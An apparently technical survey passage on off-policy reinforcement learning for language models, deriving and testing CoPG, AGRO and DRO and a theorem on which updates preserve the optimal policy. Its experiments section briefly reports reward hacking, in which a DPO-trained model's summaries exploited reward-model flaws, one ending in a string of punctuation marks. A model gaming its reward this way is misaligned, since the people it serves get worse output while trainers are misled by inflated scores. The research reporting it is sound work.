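CoPG also avoids exploding importance weights, because it adds log-ratios instead of multiplying ratios. If the token ratios between π and π_ref typically differ from one by 10%, as in the earlier example, the sum of their logarithms over 1,000 tokens has a standard deviation of about 3.2. Multiplying by a β of 0.06 reduces this to 0.19. At π*, both regularised rewards in a pair equal V*, so each pair's gradient is zero. The gradient noise therefore shrinks as the policy approaches π*, provided that a response always gets the same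 reward.

### Why π* is the only solution

The regularised reward equals V* − β log(π(y)/π*(y)), as derived earlier, so the squared difference for a pair is

β² [log(π(y)/π*(y)) − log(π(y′)/π*(y′))]².

This is zero for every pair when π = π*, and a square cannot be negative, so π* is a minimiser. If a policy π has zero loss, the ratio π(y)/π*(y) must be the same number c for all responses. Summing π(y) = cπ*(y) over the responses gives c = 1, so π = π*. Flet-Berliac and colleagues prove the theorem the same way, after rewriting the policy in terms of shifted logits.

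Their theorem assumes that π_ref, µ₁ and µ₂ can all produce exactly the same responses, and some such condition is necessary. Suppose that neither data distribution ever produces the first and best response in the three-response example. The loss then determines only the ratio between the probabilities of the other two, and it can be zero for any probability of the first. Plain gradient descent on the logits, starting from the uniform policy, ends at about (0.24, 0.67, 0.09), so the probability of the best response falls from 1/3 to about 0.24 even though that response never appears in the data.

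However, the assumption is stronger than necessary for the proof. µ₁ and µ₂ only need to cover all the responses between them, because comparing every response from one with every response from the other fixes all the ratios relative to one another. A dataset in which a strong model wrote the first response of each pair and a weak model wrote the second can satisfy this weaker condition.

Real datasets contain a handful of responses per prompt out of a practically endless number. Many policies fit those pairs equally well, and which one training finds depends on how the model generalises. The loss also constrains only the difference h(y) − h(y′). Training can reduce that loss while making both responses less likely, and the probability then goes to texts that nobody has scored. (A later section covers guarantees for finite data.)

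### Which baselines would work

Averaged over the data, the CoPG gradient is

E_µ₁[(R_π(y) − b₂) ∇log π(y)] + E_µ₂[(R_π(y′) − b₁) ∇log π(y′)],

where b₁ and b₂ are the mean regularised rewards under µ₁ and µ₂. These are two ordinary policy gradients with off-policy samples and no importance weights. The partner response supplies a one-sample estimate of each baseline.

CoPG's update is biased. In the three-response example with µ₁ = (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) and µ₂ = (0.05, 0.05, 0.9), the expected first step from the uniform policy is (+0.20, +0.21, −0.40). With fresh samples, it would be (+0.44, +0.11, −0.56), which is twice the true gradient. CoPG initially raises the probability of the second response slightly more than that of the first, because the second appears more often in the data. The bias does not change the optimum, since R_π(y) equals both baselines at π*.

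Cao and colleagues show that the baseline only has to equal V* when the policy is π*, and can differ from V* for any other policy. Flet-Berliac and colleagues' claim that the baseline "must be this specific one" is therefore too strong.

With one logit per response, we can also find out where an update stops. For samples from µ and a baseline b, the expected step on the logit of response i is

µ_i (R_i − b) − π_i E_µ[R_π − b],

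where R_i is that response's regularised reward. If all the steps are zero, each R_i − b equals π_i/µ_i times the same number. The differences R_i − b must therefore be all positive, all negative or all zero. Now let b be a weighted average of the regularised rewards. An average can't be above or below everything it averages, so the differences must be zero, and that happens only at π*. The argument works for the average under µ, the average under π, or any other average with positive weights. It also works for the constant V*, which always lies between the highest and lowest regularised rewards.

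Several baselines therefore have the right stopping point, so the choice between them depends on what a trainer can calculate. The average under the data requires only the dataset, while the average under π requires fresh responses from the current policy and V* requires many samples from π_ref for each prompt.

### The RLOO update with old samples

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) is an on-policy method that uses the leave-one-out mean as its baseline. With two responses, the baseline for each is the regularised reward of the other, and the RLOO gradient is exactly ∇ℓ. The standard justification for RLOO assumes that π has just generated both responses, but CoPG provides another that holds for responses from any source.

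The match extends to larger groups. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its language model of that name, gives the loss for k responses as

(1/(k − 1)) Σ_{i>j} (R_π(y_i) − R_π(y_j))².

Its gradient is −2β times the RLOO gradient for the same k responses. (The sum is also proportional to the variance of the regularised rewards within the group, which is the form that the next section uses.)

This makes RLOO with old samples optimum-preserving, but not unbiased. Preserving the optimum also requires that the KL coefficient be above zero, as noted earlier, and that the trainer recalculate the penalty with the current π at every step. If the trainer instead reuses the penalty stored when the response was generated, the regularised rewards are not equal at π*, so the update there is generally not zero.

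### The links to IPO and DPO

Direct alignment methods such as DPO also train on pairs from a fixed dataset, but they use only a label for which response is better. If y is the preferred response, DPO minimises

−log σ(β(h(y) − h(y′))),

where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Identity preference optimization (IPO) replaces this with a square:

(½ − β(h(y) − h(y′)))².

CoPG's squared form has the reward gap r(y) − r(y′) where IPO has ½, so Flet-Berliac and colleagues recover IPO by setting the rewards to +¼ for the preferred response and −¼ for the other. The CoPG gradient is then −1/(2β) times the gradient of the IPO loss. IPO gives every pair the same target gap, so only the frequency of conflicting labels distinguishes a response that is slightly better from one that is far better.

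DPO also relies on conflicting labels. Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators prefer y to y′ with probability σ(r(y) − r(y′)). With unlimited such labels and adequate coverage, DPO's loss is lowest when β(h(y) − h(y′)) = r(y) − r(y′), which gives the same π* as CoPG. If annotators always preferred the better response, the loss would have no minimum, because widening the gap between h(y) and h(y′) would always lower it.

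### Four methods on the three-response problem

Flet-Berliac and colleagues drew 10,000 pairs from the two data distributions, one response from each, and trained four methods on them for 100 passes, or roughly 2,000 steps. Two were ordinary policy gradients applied to the data without correction, one with no baseline and one that subtracted E_π[r], the exact mean reward under the current policy. The other two were IPO, with labels sampled from the Bradley–Terry model, and CoPG. The researchers measured regret, J(π*) − J(π), which equals β KL(π, π*).

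CoPG reached zero regret. The policy gradient without a baseline ended up worse than the policy it started from, and the other two methods improved but converged to the wrong policy. The table shows where each method stops, found by setting its expected update to zero.

| Method | Stopping point | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform policy (start) | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | 0.29 |
| Policy gradient, no baseline | (0.194, 0.250, 0.556) | 0.64 |
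| Policy gradient, baseline E_π[r] | (0.812, 0.168, 0.021) | 0.015 |
| IPO, β = 0.5 | (0.424, 0.353, 0.223) | 0.15 |
| CoPG | (0.705, 0.260, 0.035) | 0 |

Without a baseline, the regularised rewards at the stopping point are about 2.77, 2.14 and 0.74, all above zero. The policy there gives each response a probability proportional to its share of the data times its regularised reward, and the worst response makes up 80% of the data.

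The baseline E_π[r] has the opposite problem of being too high. It leaves out the KL penalty, so at π* it is 2.32, while the soft value is 2.13. This pushes the policy away from the data, mostly away from the third response, and the best response ends up with 81% instead of 71%. The regularised rewards at that point are 2.055, 2.344 and 2.384, all below the baseline of 2.385. Subtracting the penalty from the baseline would turn it into E_π[R_π], an average of the regularised rewards, and π* would be the only stopping point. The error is small in this example, but the baseline's excess at π* is β KL(π*, π_ref), so the error would be larger where the optimal policy is further from the reference.

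Most of IPO's error is one of scale, which tuning β can fix. The logistic function compresses the reward gaps of 0.5, 1.5 and 1 into average targets of 0.12, 0.32 and 0.23, so with β = 0.5 the policy stays too close to the reference. Lowering IPO's β to 0.11, while still measuring regret with β = 0.5, moves its stopping point to (0.673, 0.291, 0.036) and cuts the regret to about 0.001.

About 65% of the 10,000 pairs in the dataset contain the same response twice and have no effect on CoPG, and only about 150 compare the two best responses. CoPG still finds π* exactly, because the rewards are free of noise and every pair is therefore consistent with the same solution.

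In *ShiQ*, Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with CoPG, DPO and their own ShiQ algorithm. CoPG and ShiQ both converged to π*, ShiQ slightly faster. DPO did not, because in this version the option with the higher reward was always preferred.

*Performance, Efficiency and Collapse* (2026), which trains code models on datasets such as CodeNet, argues that uncorrected policy gradients on fixed data are effectively on-policy, because people wrote both the pretraining text and the dataset. This may hold for the first few updates. But in the three-response problem, the update without a baseline stops at the same point wherever it starts, so a policy that began as an exact copy of the data would also end with a regret of 0.64.

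### Tests on language models

The main test used the Reddit TL;DR dataset, where the task is to summarise a post. Flet-Berliac and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on human-written summaries to get the reference policy. They trained a reward model on the dataset's preference pairs, then used it to score the responses in those same pairs. CoPG trained on these scores, while DPO and IPO trained on the same pairs with the higher-scoring response labelled as preferred. The runs lasted two passes over the data, and every 50 steps the reward model scored the policy's summaries of 128 held-out posts.

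CoPG increased the reward when β was between 0.03 and 0.1, and did best at 0.06. Higher values kept the policy close to the reference and gave smaller gains. At 0.01, training became unstable and the reward fell, although the validation loss looked normal.

The squared form may explain this, because matching a reward gap of 1 requires a log-ratio gap of about 17 at β = 0.06 and 100 at β = 0.01. For a 40-token summary, a gap of 100 means changing the probability of every token by a factor of about 12. The problem may not have shown up in the validation loss because that loss covers only responses from the dataset, whereas the reward test covers what the model now writes. DPO also became unstable at its lowest β, but IPO did not at any value tested.

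For the final comparison, each method used its best β (0.06 for CoPG, 0.1 for DPO and 0.01 for IPO) and the evaluation grew to 1,024 posts. CoPG's reward rose faster than IPO's and stayed higher, and DPO came last. Since each method had its own β, IPO's scale problem can't explain the gap. CoPG also had more information, because it trained on the scores themselves.

Flet-Berliac and colleagues expected DPO to reach the same optimum in the limit, and suggest that it fell short because it would need many rankings of the same pair. More rankings would not have helped here, because the reward model ranks a given pair the same way every time, so repeated labels contain no information about the size of the gap between the two rewards.

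A second test used HH, a dataset of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, and plotted reward against KL divergence from the reference policy. CoPG achieved higher rewards at lower divergence than IPO and DPO, and DPO tended to diverge the most. This comparison is more informative than reward alone, because a method can often increase reward by moving further from the reference.

In both tests, the reward model's scores serve as the ground truth. The reward model agreed with human preferences on 89.1% of its training pairs but only 72.8% of the validation pairs, and the policies were trained on its scores for those same training pairs. The experiments therefore show that CoPG can raise a given score without new samples, but not that people would like the summaries better. After two passes over the data, Flet-Berliac and colleagues began to notice signs of reward hacking, where the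 text exploits flaws in the reward model. One summary from late in the DPO model's training ended in a long string of question and exclamation marks.

### Later results and use at Cohere

Clavier and colleagues also compared CoPG with other methods on a more recent 7-billion-parameter Cohere model. On the HH data, CoPG and ShiQ reached similar rewards at similar KL divergence, and both did better than DPO and direct reward optimization (DRO). DRO needs only one response per prompt because it trains a second network to estimate the soft value. ShiQ also works with single responses, but it gets its baseline from the model's own logits. These results support CoPG, but they are not an independent replication because the two papers share five authors.

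In the same experiments, CoPG did worse than ShiQ on longer tasks. CoPG uses a single reward for the whole interaction, whereas ShiQ can use the reward from each step. In a small grid world with one reward on the way and another at the end, only ShiQ consistently collected both. On BFCL-V3, a benchmark where a model calls tools over several turns, CoPG improved the total reward, but ShiQ did better.

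*Command A* describes the largest known use. Cohere used CoPG on fixed data to train the model in tool use and programming. For programming, the reward was the share of unit tests that the code passed, or −1 if the response contained no valid code. Developers added three measures to keep training stable:

- They started from a merged model, made by averaging the parameters of several fine-tuned models.
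- They mixed in steps of ordinary supervised training on high-quality examples.
- They merged the result with the model from before reinforcement learning.

The supervised steps make good responses more likely in absolute terms, which the pairwise loss does not ensure. They also change the optimum, so the theorem no longer applies to the final model. Cohere doesn't isolate CoPG's contribution to Command A's results. Lambert lists CoPG among the algorithms that could make asynchronous training easier but have not been central to practice.

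Flet-Berliac and colleagues did not compare CoPG with PPO or RLOO in online training, where the model keeps generating new responses. With only fresh samples and one step per batch, CoPG and RLOO make identical updates, so a useful comparison of the two would need a replay buffer or a mixture of old and new data. Cohere used CoPG online in the last stage of training Command A, with two fresh responses per prompt, but published no comparison with other algorithms.

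Training on fresh samples also has a drawback. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) construct a problem where the initial policy gives the best response with probability at least 1/6. REINFORCE with exact gradients makes that response exponentially rare before its probability recovers, even though the average reward rises throughout. They call this coverage collapse, and a KL penalty towards the initial model does not prevent it. They warn that the squared loss on pairs is prone to the same collapse when the samples come from the policy and the reference stays fixed. With one step per batch, this follows because the expected update is proportional to REINFORCE's. To avoid the collapse, they reset the reference to the latest policy at regular intervals, as the related algorithm REBEL does.

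A fixed dataset avoids this problem because the best response, if it is in the data, keeps appearing at the same rate however unlikely the policy has made it. For a softmax policy whose logits are linear in its parameters, the normalising constant cancels in h(y) − h(y′), so the loss is a convex quadratic with no false minima. This guarantee does not extend to large language models, and a response that is rare in the data still has little influence on each step.

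## AGRO and the correction to its baseline

Contrastive Policy Gradient pushes the regularised rewards of two responses towards each other. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (Tang, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) introduces Any-Generation Reward Optimization (AGRO), which does the same for a whole group of responses. Two versions of the paper appeared in March 2025, and the AISTATS conference published a later one under the same title (Tang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026).

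AGRO subtracts the same baseline in both 2025 versions, but the explanation of the baseline's effect changed. According to version 1, the baseline affects only the noise, so a trainer could safely replace it or leave it out. The correction in version 2 implies that replacing or omitting the baseline would change what the model learns.

### From a constant to a loss

At the optimal policy π*, every response to a prompt has the same regularised reward, V*. Numbers that are all equal have zero variance, so AGRO minimises the variance of the regularised reward under the behaviour policy µ. For one prompt, the loss is

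L(π) = ½ Var_µ(R_π(y)) = ½ E_µ[(R_π(y) − m)²], with m = E_µ[R_π(y)].

The full loss averages this over prompts. V* does not appear in it, so nobody has to estimate the soft value.

A variance is half the average squared difference between two independent draws, so with two responses per group AGRO is the pairwise loss from the previous section. The same uniqueness argument applies, so π* is the only policy with zero loss, provided that µ covers every response that π_ref can produce.

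AGRO's loss has a precedent in variational inference, which approximates an intractable distribution, the posterior, with a simpler one. In *VarGrad*, Richter, Boustati and colleagues (2020) minimise the variance of the log-ratio between the two, which they call the log-variance loss. Because R_π(y) = V* − β log(π(y)/π*(y)), the variance of R_π is β² times the variance of log(π/π*), so AGRO's loss is a log-variance loss with π* as the posterior. In an appendix to *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024) had already written the same variance under µ for language models.

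### The gradient, line by line

Hold µ fixed and differentiate with respect to the parameters of π:

∇L = E_µ[(R_π − m)(∇R_π − ∇m)]

= E_µ[(R_π − m) ∇R_π] − E_µ[R_π − m] ∇m

= E_µ[(R_π − m) ∇R_π]

= −β E_µ[(R_π − m) ∇log π].

The second term in the second line vanishes because m is the mean of R_π under µ. The last line follows because R_π depends on the parameters only through −β log π. Gradient descent on L therefore moves the parameters along

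E_µ[(R_π − m) ∇log π],

which is the uncorrected off-policy update g(b) from the first section with b = m. The baseline comes out of the differentiation, so nobody has to add it afterwards to reduce noise.

In the three-response problem with µ = (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) and a uniform starting policy, m starts at 1.35, which produces the biased first step described in the first section. As training makes the third response less likely than it is under π_ref, the KL term raises that response's regularised reward, and m rises too. At π*, m equals the soft value, 2.125.

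### What changed between the versions

In version 1, Tang and colleagues justified the baseline with the argument that works for on-policy sampling. They wrote that one could subtract it "without introducing any bias", because the term m ∇log π averages to zero under µ. They corrected this in version 2, dated 28 March 2025. The term comes from the objective and does not generally average to zero under µ.

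The correction is right because, as the first section showed, the average score under µ is generally not zero unless µ = π. At the first step of the toy problem, the term averages 1.35 × (−0.233, −0.133, +0.367), or about (−0.315, −0.180, +0.495), which is larger than the step that remains after subtracting it.

The derivation above needs only that the average of R_π − m under µ is zero, which holds for any µ by the definition of m. Version 1 instead needed the average of the score ∇log π to be zero under µ, which is guaranteed only when the samples come from π itself.

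The algorithm was sound in both versions because it subtracted m and so followed the gradient of L. The mistake in the explanation could only cause problems for someone who relied on it to change the algorithm. For example, a trainer might keep the KL penalty in the reward but subtract the mean of the rewards without the penalty. This would be harmless if baselines only affected noise. The table shows the result of each choice in the toy problem, using exact averages.

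| Baseline | First step | Stopping point | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean regularised reward, m | (+0.115, +0.130, −0.245) | (0.705, 0.260, 0.035) | 0 |
| Mean plain reward, 1.35 | (+0.115, +0.130, −0.245) | (0.42, 0.43, 0.15) | 0.11 |
| None | (−0.200, −0.050, +0.250) | (0.22, 0.32, 0.46) | 0.51 |

The first two rows begin with the same step because the penalty is zero when π equals π_ref. They separate only as m rises while the plain mean stays at 1.35. The difference might not show in a short run, and it would remain even with more data.

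Version 2 does not carry the correction through. Where Tang and colleagues discuss the baseline they use in practice, they still describe it as adding no bias and helping only with variance. This is true in one sense, since the sampled update has the right average for ∇L. It is not true in the sense a reader is likely to take from it, that the average would be the same without the baseline. Their breakdown of the gradient also leaves the baseline out. With h = log(π/π_ref), the complete version has three terms:

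E_µ[r ∇log π] − (β/2) ∇E_µ[h²] − m E_µ[∇log π].

Richemond and colleagues got this right ten months before AGRO. They warned that the value they subtract from the reward is "not simply a baseline used for the purpose of variance reduction", and that removing it would bias the gradient when the samples come from µ. Yunhao Tang and Rémi Munos co-wrote both papers.

### Estimating the mean from a group

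The mean m runs over everything µ could write, but a trainer has only n responses to each prompt. AGRO estimates m for response i with the leave-one-out mean m₋ᵢ, the average regularised reward of the other n − 1 responses, and updates along

(1/n) Σ (R_π(y_i) − m₋ᵢ) ∇log π(y_i).

Because µ draws the responses independently, m₋ᵢ is independent of y_i. The average of m₋ᵢ ∇log π(y_i) is therefore m E_µ[∇log π], so the estimate is unbiased for the gradient of L (up to the factor −β), though not for the gradient of J.

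As before, including the response's own reward in the mean changes only the size of the step. If R̄ is the mean over all n responses, then

R_π(y_i) − R̄ = ((n − 1)/n) (R_π(y_i) − m₋ᵢ).

With four responses, the factor is 3/4. The identity holds exactly for each response, so it does not depend on the distribution the responses came from. An implementation can use automatic differentiation on half the sample variance of the group's regularised rewards. If the variance is computed with a divisor of n − 1, the resulting gradient is −β times the leave-one-out update.

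For example, if one of four answers to a mathematics problem is correct and the policy has not yet moved from π_ref, the correct answer gets a multiplier of +1 and each wrong answer gets −1/3. With the full group mean as the baseline, these become +0.75 and −0.25. If all four answers are wrong, their rewards are equal, but their regularised rewards can still differ once training has moved the policy. AGRO then evens out the log-ratios h, because π* changes the probabilities of equally good answers by the same factor.

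Larger groups give a less noisy baseline. If the regularised rewards have variance σ² under µ, the multiplier R_π(y_i) − m₋ᵢ has variance σ²n/(n − 1), which is 2σ² for pairs and about 1.33σ² for groups of four. Richter and colleagues show that, in variational inference, the leave-one-out coefficients are close to those that minimise the variance of the gradient estimate.

Like CoPG, AGRO does not need µ(y). A group can mix responses from different sources because they all have the same regularised reward at π*.

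### One response per prompt: DRO

Much of the feedback that a deployed chatbot collects is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer. A single answer has no group to supply a mean. Direct reward optimization (DRO), which the previous section mentioned as a competitor to CoPG, replaces the group mean with a learned value function V(x). Richemond and colleagues minimise

½ E_µ[(r(y) − β h(y) − V(x))²]

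over the policy and the value function together. For a fixed policy, the best V(x) is E_µ[R_π], which is AGRO's m. Substituting it back turns the DRO loss into the variance loss. Richemond and colleagues prove that (π*, V*) is the only joint minimum if µ and π_ref can produce the same responses. The two networks can be trained side by side, with nothing in the loss to tie V to π.

In practice V is never exact, and Richemond and colleagues bound the damage. Let π_V be the policy that minimises the loss for a fixed value V, and let m_V be the mean regularised reward under µ for that policy. Then for every response,

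|log(π_V(y)/π*(y))| ≤ (2/β) max |(m_V − V)(1 − π_V/µ)|,

where the maximum is over responses. The bound is a product of two errors, one in the value and one in the match between policy and data. If π_V equals µ, the second factor is zero, and a wrong value costs nothing. This is the familiar on-policy rule, recovered as a special case. Off-policy, the same error in V costs more when the policy is far from the data or β is small. The middle row of the table above is an example, since the plain mean of 1.35 acts as a frozen V.

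Using a single baseline value for a whole batch of different prompts is wrong for the same reason. With β = 0.5 and rewards of 0 or 1, a problem that the reference model solves 90% of the time has a soft value of 0.95, and one that it solves 10% of the time has a soft value of 0.25. If their average, 0.60, is the shared baseline, the update at π* makes every sampled answer to the easy problem more likely and every sampled answer to the hard problem less likely, including the correct ones.

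Richemond and colleagues compared learning a value for each prompt with using a single value per batch. They trained T5 models on UltraFeedback, a dataset of scored responses, and used the language model PaLM 2 to compare the trained models' responses with the starting model's. After 10,000 steps, the win rate was 76.6% with a value for each prompt and 72.1% with a single value per batch. Letting the policy and the value function share one network lowered the win rate from 76.6% to 55.5%. A version without a value network, which computes the variance across a batch of different prompts, improved on the starting model but did worse than the version with a value network, as expected from the argument about soft values.

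Their main comparison was with Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), another method for single responses. DRO won 63.4% of direct comparisons with a 770-million-parameter model and 57.5% with a 3-billion-parameter model. The comparison was somewhat uneven because DRO trained on numerical scores, whereas KTO got only a label for whether each score was above the batch average. Richemond and colleagues did search three values of β for KTO and used a default of 1.0 for DRO. However, in a separate test, 1.0 was the best of the same three values for DRO. They describe the study as limited in tasks and scale.

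### An extra term for fresh samples

If µ is the current policy but we still hold it fixed while differentiating, the AGRO gradient is −β times the ordinary policy gradient ∇J. Richter and colleagues found the corresponding equality in variational inference. On-policy AGRO differs because its sampling distribution also depends on the parameters. Differentiating that as well gives

∇L = −β ∇J + ½ E_π[(R_π − m)² ∇log π].

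The extra term is zero at π*, where every response's regularised reward equals m, so the update still preserves the optimum. Elsewhere, descending L makes responses less likely if their regularised rewards are far from the mean, whether they are unusually good or unusually bad.

This can work against learning. Suppose that the reference model solves a problem with probability p, that rewards are 0 or 1, and that training starts at π_ref. The first expected step on the logit for a correct answer is then

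p(1 − p) [β − ½(1 − 2p)].

The full step is negative whenever p is below ½ − β. With β = 0.1 and p = 0.2, the ordinary part is +0.016 and the extra part is −0.048, which gives a total of −0.032. Exact descent would continue towards a policy that is always wrong, because such a policy's own samples also have almost no variance. The uniqueness argument does not rule this out, because it holds only if µ keeps covering every response, and a policy that collapses stops covering them.

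The extra term helps on problems that the model already solves more than half the time, so its overall effect depends on the mix of problems. A trainer can avoid the risk by holding the sampling distribution fixed, which gives β∇J.

### Tests on a small problem and on MATH

Tang and colleagues first tested AGRO on a tabular problem small enough that they could give each response its own parameter and calculate the optimum. With off-policy samples, AGRO reached the optimum, but an ordinary KL-regularised policy gradient did not.

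The three-response problem shows how such a miss can happen. Let the trainer average the reward part of the gradient under µ, with the mean reward as its baseline, and add the exact gradient of the penalty, −β∇KL(π, π_ref). The reward part pushes the third logit down by 0.245 at every step. The penalty pushes back in proportion to π(y), which shrinks as the response becomes rarer, and with β = 0.5 its push never exceeds β/e, or 0.184. The third response therefore disappears altogether, and the policy approaches (0.485, 0.515, 0), with the second-best response slightly ahead. In AGRO the same push is proportional to µ(y), which stays at 0.7, times a log-ratio that grows without limit. It eventually balances the reward. (A later section covers ways to estimate the gradient of the KL penalty.)

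The larger experiments used Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, and the MATH benchmark of competition problems, with four sampled responses per prompt. Tang and colleagues compared the methods in three settings.

With on-policy sampling, AGRO improved accuracy by about 7 percentage points, while the regularised policy gradient improved it by about 4. This is the clearest difference in the paper, but it is not evidence for the baseline. With fresh samples, the baseline changes only the noise in the ordinary part of the gradient, and the average of that part is the same in both methods. The three-point gap must come from something else, such as the extra term, the way the code handles the penalty, or tuning.

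Fully offline training, where the responses never change, tests the theory more directly. Tang and colleagues report that their method outperforms the baseline methods both on-policy and off-policy, and the off-policy evidence comes mainly from fully offline training. When they replayed half of the samples and generated the rest afresh, the methods performed almost equally well.

We would expect that near-tie from the algebra. If half of the samples come from π, the average score of those samples is zero, so the average over the whole batch is half that of the replayed part. When the replayed responses come from a fairly recent checkpoint, the batch average is small, and the baseline and the form of the penalty matter little. Most training systems work more like this than like a fully offline run, so the practical gain from AGRO may be modest for them.

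The MATH runs end too far from the optimal policy π* to show whether a method converges to it. With β = 0.1, π* would answer correctly more than 99% of the time on a problem that the reference model solves only 1% of the time, and a gain of 7 points is a small part of that distance. The MATH results therefore mostly measure how fast each method improves at the start, and the evidence on where it converges comes from the tabular test.

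Tang and colleagues also caution that training can still be unstable when the data are extremely off-policy. One possible cause is the regularised reward in the loss. Suppose that β is 0.05 and that the policy has made a wrong answer in the dataset e⁴⁰ times less likely than π_ref does, which for a 1,000-token answer takes a drop of only about 4% per token. Its regularised reward is then 0 + 0.05 × 40 = 2, twice that of a correct answer whose probability has not changed. AGRO therefore makes the wrong answer more likely. This is the correct direction, since at this β π* makes no answer more than e²⁰ times less likely than π_ref does, but one such answer can dominate the update for its group.

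## A proof that only two kinds of update preserve the optimum

Exact sequence weights preserve the optimal policy π*, as do Contrastive Policy Gradient (CoPG) and AGRO. In October 2026, Cao and colleagues proved that, within a broad class of updates, an update preserves π* only if it either weights whole responses by exact importance weights or combines the KL penalty with a baseline equal to the soft value.

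### The theorem

For a single prompt, the theorem covers updates of the form

G(π) = E_µ[ω(y) (R(y) − b) ∇log π(y)].

The weight ω(y) can be any function of the whole response. R(y) is either the plain reward r(y) or the regularised reward R_π(y), and the baseline b depends on the prompt but not on the response. Both ω and b may change with the policy. This form includes the unweighted update (ω = 1), exact and truncated sequence weights, and GSPO's length-normalised weight. It excludes methods that give each token its own weight, give each prefix its own baseline, or apply the KL penalty as a separate term, so it does not cover PPO and GRPO as published.

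A policy is a stationary point if the expected step is zero for every prefix and every next token, treating each of those logits as a free parameter. Suppose that π* is a stationary point, and that µ produces only responses that π_ref can also produce. Then the following holds at π*:

- With the KL penalty, either ω(y) = K π*(y)/µ(y) for every response in the data, where K is the same for all responses to the prompt, or b = V*.
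- Without the KL penalty, ω(y) = K π*(y)/µ(y) for every response whose reward differs from b.

### Why there are no other options

Start with responses of one token, and write M(y) = µ(y) ω(y) (R(y) − b) for the total push that response y receives at π*. The expected step on its logit is M(y) − π*(y) S, where S is the sum of M over all responses. If every step is zero, then

µ(y) ω(y) (R(y) − b) = S π*(y).

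For longer responses, stationarity requires that, after every prefix, the total push on all continuations be divided among the possible next tokens in the proportions given by π*. Multiplying these proportions along a response gives the same equation for whole responses.

With the KL penalty included, R(y) equals V* for every response at the optimum, so R(y) − b is constant. If this constant is not zero, dividing the equation by it shows that ω(y) must be proportional to π*(y)/µ(y). If it is zero, b equals V* and the equation holds for any weights.

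Without the penalty, π* puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses, so the right-hand side is zero for every other response. Each of these other responses must have a weight of zero or a reward equal to the baseline b, and b can't equal several different rewards. This is why the unweighted update with a mean-reward baseline settled on the second-best response in Yao and colleagues' example.

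Right-or-wrong rewards allow an exception. With b = 0 and no weights, wrong answers contribute nothing, so the update is supervised fine-tuning on the correct ones. It stops at the policy that gives only correct answers, in the same proportions as µ does. That policy is optimal when there is no penalty, and the constant weight of 1 is proportional to its importance weights on correct answers, as the theorem requires.

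### What the theorem leaves open

Cao and colleagues stress that their conditions are only necessary, so meeting them does not guarantee that training works. For example, the constant K could be negative. An update with ω = −π/µ has a zero average at π* and meets the condition, but everywhere else it moves down the objective.

The conditions also apply only at π*. With the earlier mixed data distribution, µ = (0.075, 0.125, 0.8), the largest importance weight at the optimum is 9.4. A cap of 10 on the weights therefore has no effect at π*, and the update preserves the optimum with any baseline, although it is biased at policies that give the first response more than 75% of the time. With a cap of 8, the update needs b = V* to preserve the optimum. For a real language model, the largest weight at π* is unknown, so a trainer can't check whether the cap exceeds it. Using the group mean of the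 regularised rewards as the baseline makes this check unnecessary, but leaves the update biased at other policies.

In a neural network, the same parameters affect many logits. If the step on every logit is zero, the step on the parameters is zero too, so both ways of preserving the optimum still work. The converse can fail, because non-zero steps on different logits might cancel in the shared parameters. The proof therefore doesn't strictly rule out other updates for a particular network, but they would preserve the optimum only by coincidence.

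### Random replies break the constant reward

A soft-value baseline relies on the regularised rewards all being equal at π*. This equality requires deterministic transitions, which ordinary text generation always has.

Transitions may not be deterministic when the model acts as an agent. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that writes some reasoning and code, receives an observation from an environment, and continues from there. The framework allows the observation to be random. An interpreter that always returns the same output for the same program is deterministic, but a search engine whose results change, or a person who replies in the middle of the episode, is not.

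Suppose a model calls a tool, which returns useful information half the time and an error message otherwise. The reference model then solves the problem 90% of the time after useful information and 10% of the time after an error. With β = 0.5, the soft values after the two replies are 0.95 and 0.25. At π*, each response's regularised reward equals the soft value after the reply it contains, so the group mean is 0.60 and no response has a regularised reward equal to that mean.

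If the data come from the reference model, the expected step at π* on the logit of a correct answer is −0.015 after useful information and +0.062 after an error. The update therefore lowers the model's accuracy when the tool works and raises its accuracy after errors above the optimal level given the penalty. The tool's random reply acts like a new prompt halfway through, so the update fails for the same reason that sharing one baseline between different prompts failed in the previous section.

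Leaving the tool's tokens out of the loss doesn't help, because the calculation above already excludes them. A separate baseline for the text after each tool reply would help, but it requires several continuations of the same reply or a learned value function. The tokens before the reply can keep the prompt's baseline, since averaging over replies brings their expected regularised reward back to V*. Exact sequence weights also remain correct when replies are random, because the tool's probabilities are the same under π and µ and cancel in the ratio.

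### The link to Bellman residuals

Value-based reinforcement learning trains a model to predict future reward and derives the policy from the predictions. Let s be the text so far, a the next token and s′ the text after adding a. A function Q(s, a) predicts the best regularised outcome after choosing a. It implies a soft value for s and a policy:

V_Q(s) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/β),

π_Q(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) exp((Q(s, a) − V_Q(s))/β).

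A correct prediction equals the immediate reward plus the soft value of the next state. The difference, Q(s, a) − r(s, a) − V_Q(s′), is the Bellman residual. The classical method squares the residual at each step and minimises the total. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, instead add up the residuals over a whole response and square the sum. Rearranging the formula for π_Q gives Q(s, a) = β log(π_Q(a | s)/π_ref(a | s)) + V_Q(s). After this substitution, all the intermediate soft values cancel, and the sum for prompt x and response y is

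V_Q(x) − R_π(y), with π = π_Q.

The average square under µ is then

E_µ[(V_Q(x) − R_π(y))²] = Var_µ(R_π(y)) + (V_Q(x) − m)²,

where m is the mean regularised reward under µ. Adding a constant to Q for every possible first token changes V_Q(x) but not the policy, so a sufficiently flexible model can make the last term zero. What remains is AGRO's variance loss, apart from a factor of ½. Cao and colleagues use this argument to prove that the two losses have the same minimising policies. The equivalence gives another reason why the variance loss works with anyone's data: correct predictions satisfy the Bellman equation whatever distribution supplied the examples.

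The summed residual has the same form as the loss of DRO, the single-response method in the previous section, but V_Q(x) comes from the language model's own logits instead of a second network. Training therefore needs only one response per prompt, with one reward.

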